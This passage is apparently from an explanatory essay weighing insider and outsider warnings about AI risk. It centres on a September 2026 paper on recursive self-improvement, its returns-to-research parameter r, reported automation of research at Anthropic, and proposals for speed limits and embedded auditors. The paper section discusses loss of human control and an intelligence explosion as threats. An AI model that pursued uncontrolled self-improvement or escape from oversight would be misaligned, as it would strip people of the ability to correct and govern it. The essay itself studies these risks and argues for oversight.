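An insider's warning is still as strong as evidence as it was before, but an insider's silence is now almost no evidence of safety. So if the employer would prefer that no one raise an alarm, a conflict of interest weakens an insider's reassurance far more than an insider's warning.

Huang told CBS that people in the industry who warn of doom must have hidden motives, perhaps politics or a wish for attention. Hinton told *The Guardian* that he believed Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understood the risks and preferred the money. Both were guessing at other people's motives. But a warning from someone at Nvidia would be more surprising, and therefore more informative, than one from someone at Anthropic, whose chief executive gives such warnings himself.

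Outsiders such as Hawking and Rees had no shares in an AI company and no research grant to protect. That independence is useful when the outsider knows enough to use it, as Kent did when he checked the Brookhaven panel's reasoning. It adds very little by itself, since most people who know nothing about AI are also independent of AI companies. The physicists of 2014 could speak freely, but much of their view came from Russell, and they had little of their own to add.

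The people who best combine knowledge of AI with freedom to speak about it are probably those who have left the companies, like Hinton, or never joined, like most university researchers. Many of those university researchers, though, take company money or hope for a company job. Neither group has access to the newest systems, which companies keep private for months.

### The paper of September 2026

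The paper by Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026, shows how much the warnings now come from people outside physics. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Dawn Song of Berkeley, who according to Stan also works for Meta. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek and the legal scholar Christoph Winter are also among them. None of these people made their name in physics, although Hinton has a Nobel Prize in the subject. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that LeCun took no part.

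Horvitz's name is perhaps the most telling. As president of the AAAI, he had set up the panel that looked at long-term risks in 2009, and its members were sceptical that machines would ever improve themselves explosively. The new paper is about that possibility, which Hawking and his co-authors had relied on in 2014.

Anthropic has now provided some evidence. It reported that in August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Only thousands of people do such research at the leading companies. If AI systems did it as well as the best of them, one company's computers could, by one estimate, run the equivalent of millions of such researchers.

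Whether this would start an explosion depends on a number they call *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. In a simple model where the workforce of AI researchers grows in step with the software, each doubling takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, every doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last and progress slows down. If r is 1.2, every doubling takes 11 per cent less time, and if it is 1.9, 28 per cent less. The boundary is at 1, as it is for a chain reaction in uranium.

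Past progress in three areas of AI research gives central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to 董's article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. The paper it covers estimates that, with such returns and fully automated research, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. These estimates are based on research done by people using increasingly powerful computers, and they may not hold for research without people.

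*“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that the authors call an explosion far from certain and say that a shortage of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs might prevent it. They treat extinction as the extreme case, one possible result of losing control of AI, and also discuss wars and the concentration of power. Their warning is more careful than Hawking's sentence to the BBC, partly because they include an economist and a philosopher.

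The newer objections apply to it regardless of credentials. Clark was a technology journalist before he co-founded Anthropic, and his authority comes from what he has seen there, not from research in machine learning. He and Pachocki wrote in a personal capacity, but they did not have to give up their shares to do so. Ng might add that companies benefit when famous scientists say their products can nearly replace the world's best researchers.

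The recommendations don't fit that suspicion well. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to set a speed limit on AI progress and shut down dangerous experiments, and the companies furthest ahead would lose most from either. Compliance might still be hardest for small firms, so LeCun's worry about concentration remains. The paper's key evidence also comes from the companies. Anthropic itself measured the rise from 1 to 26 per cent, and outsiders have had to take its word for it. Chan and colleagues ask governments to place independent auditors inside the leading companies. With full access, these auditors would know what the staff know without owning shares in the company. HotNews.ro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models.
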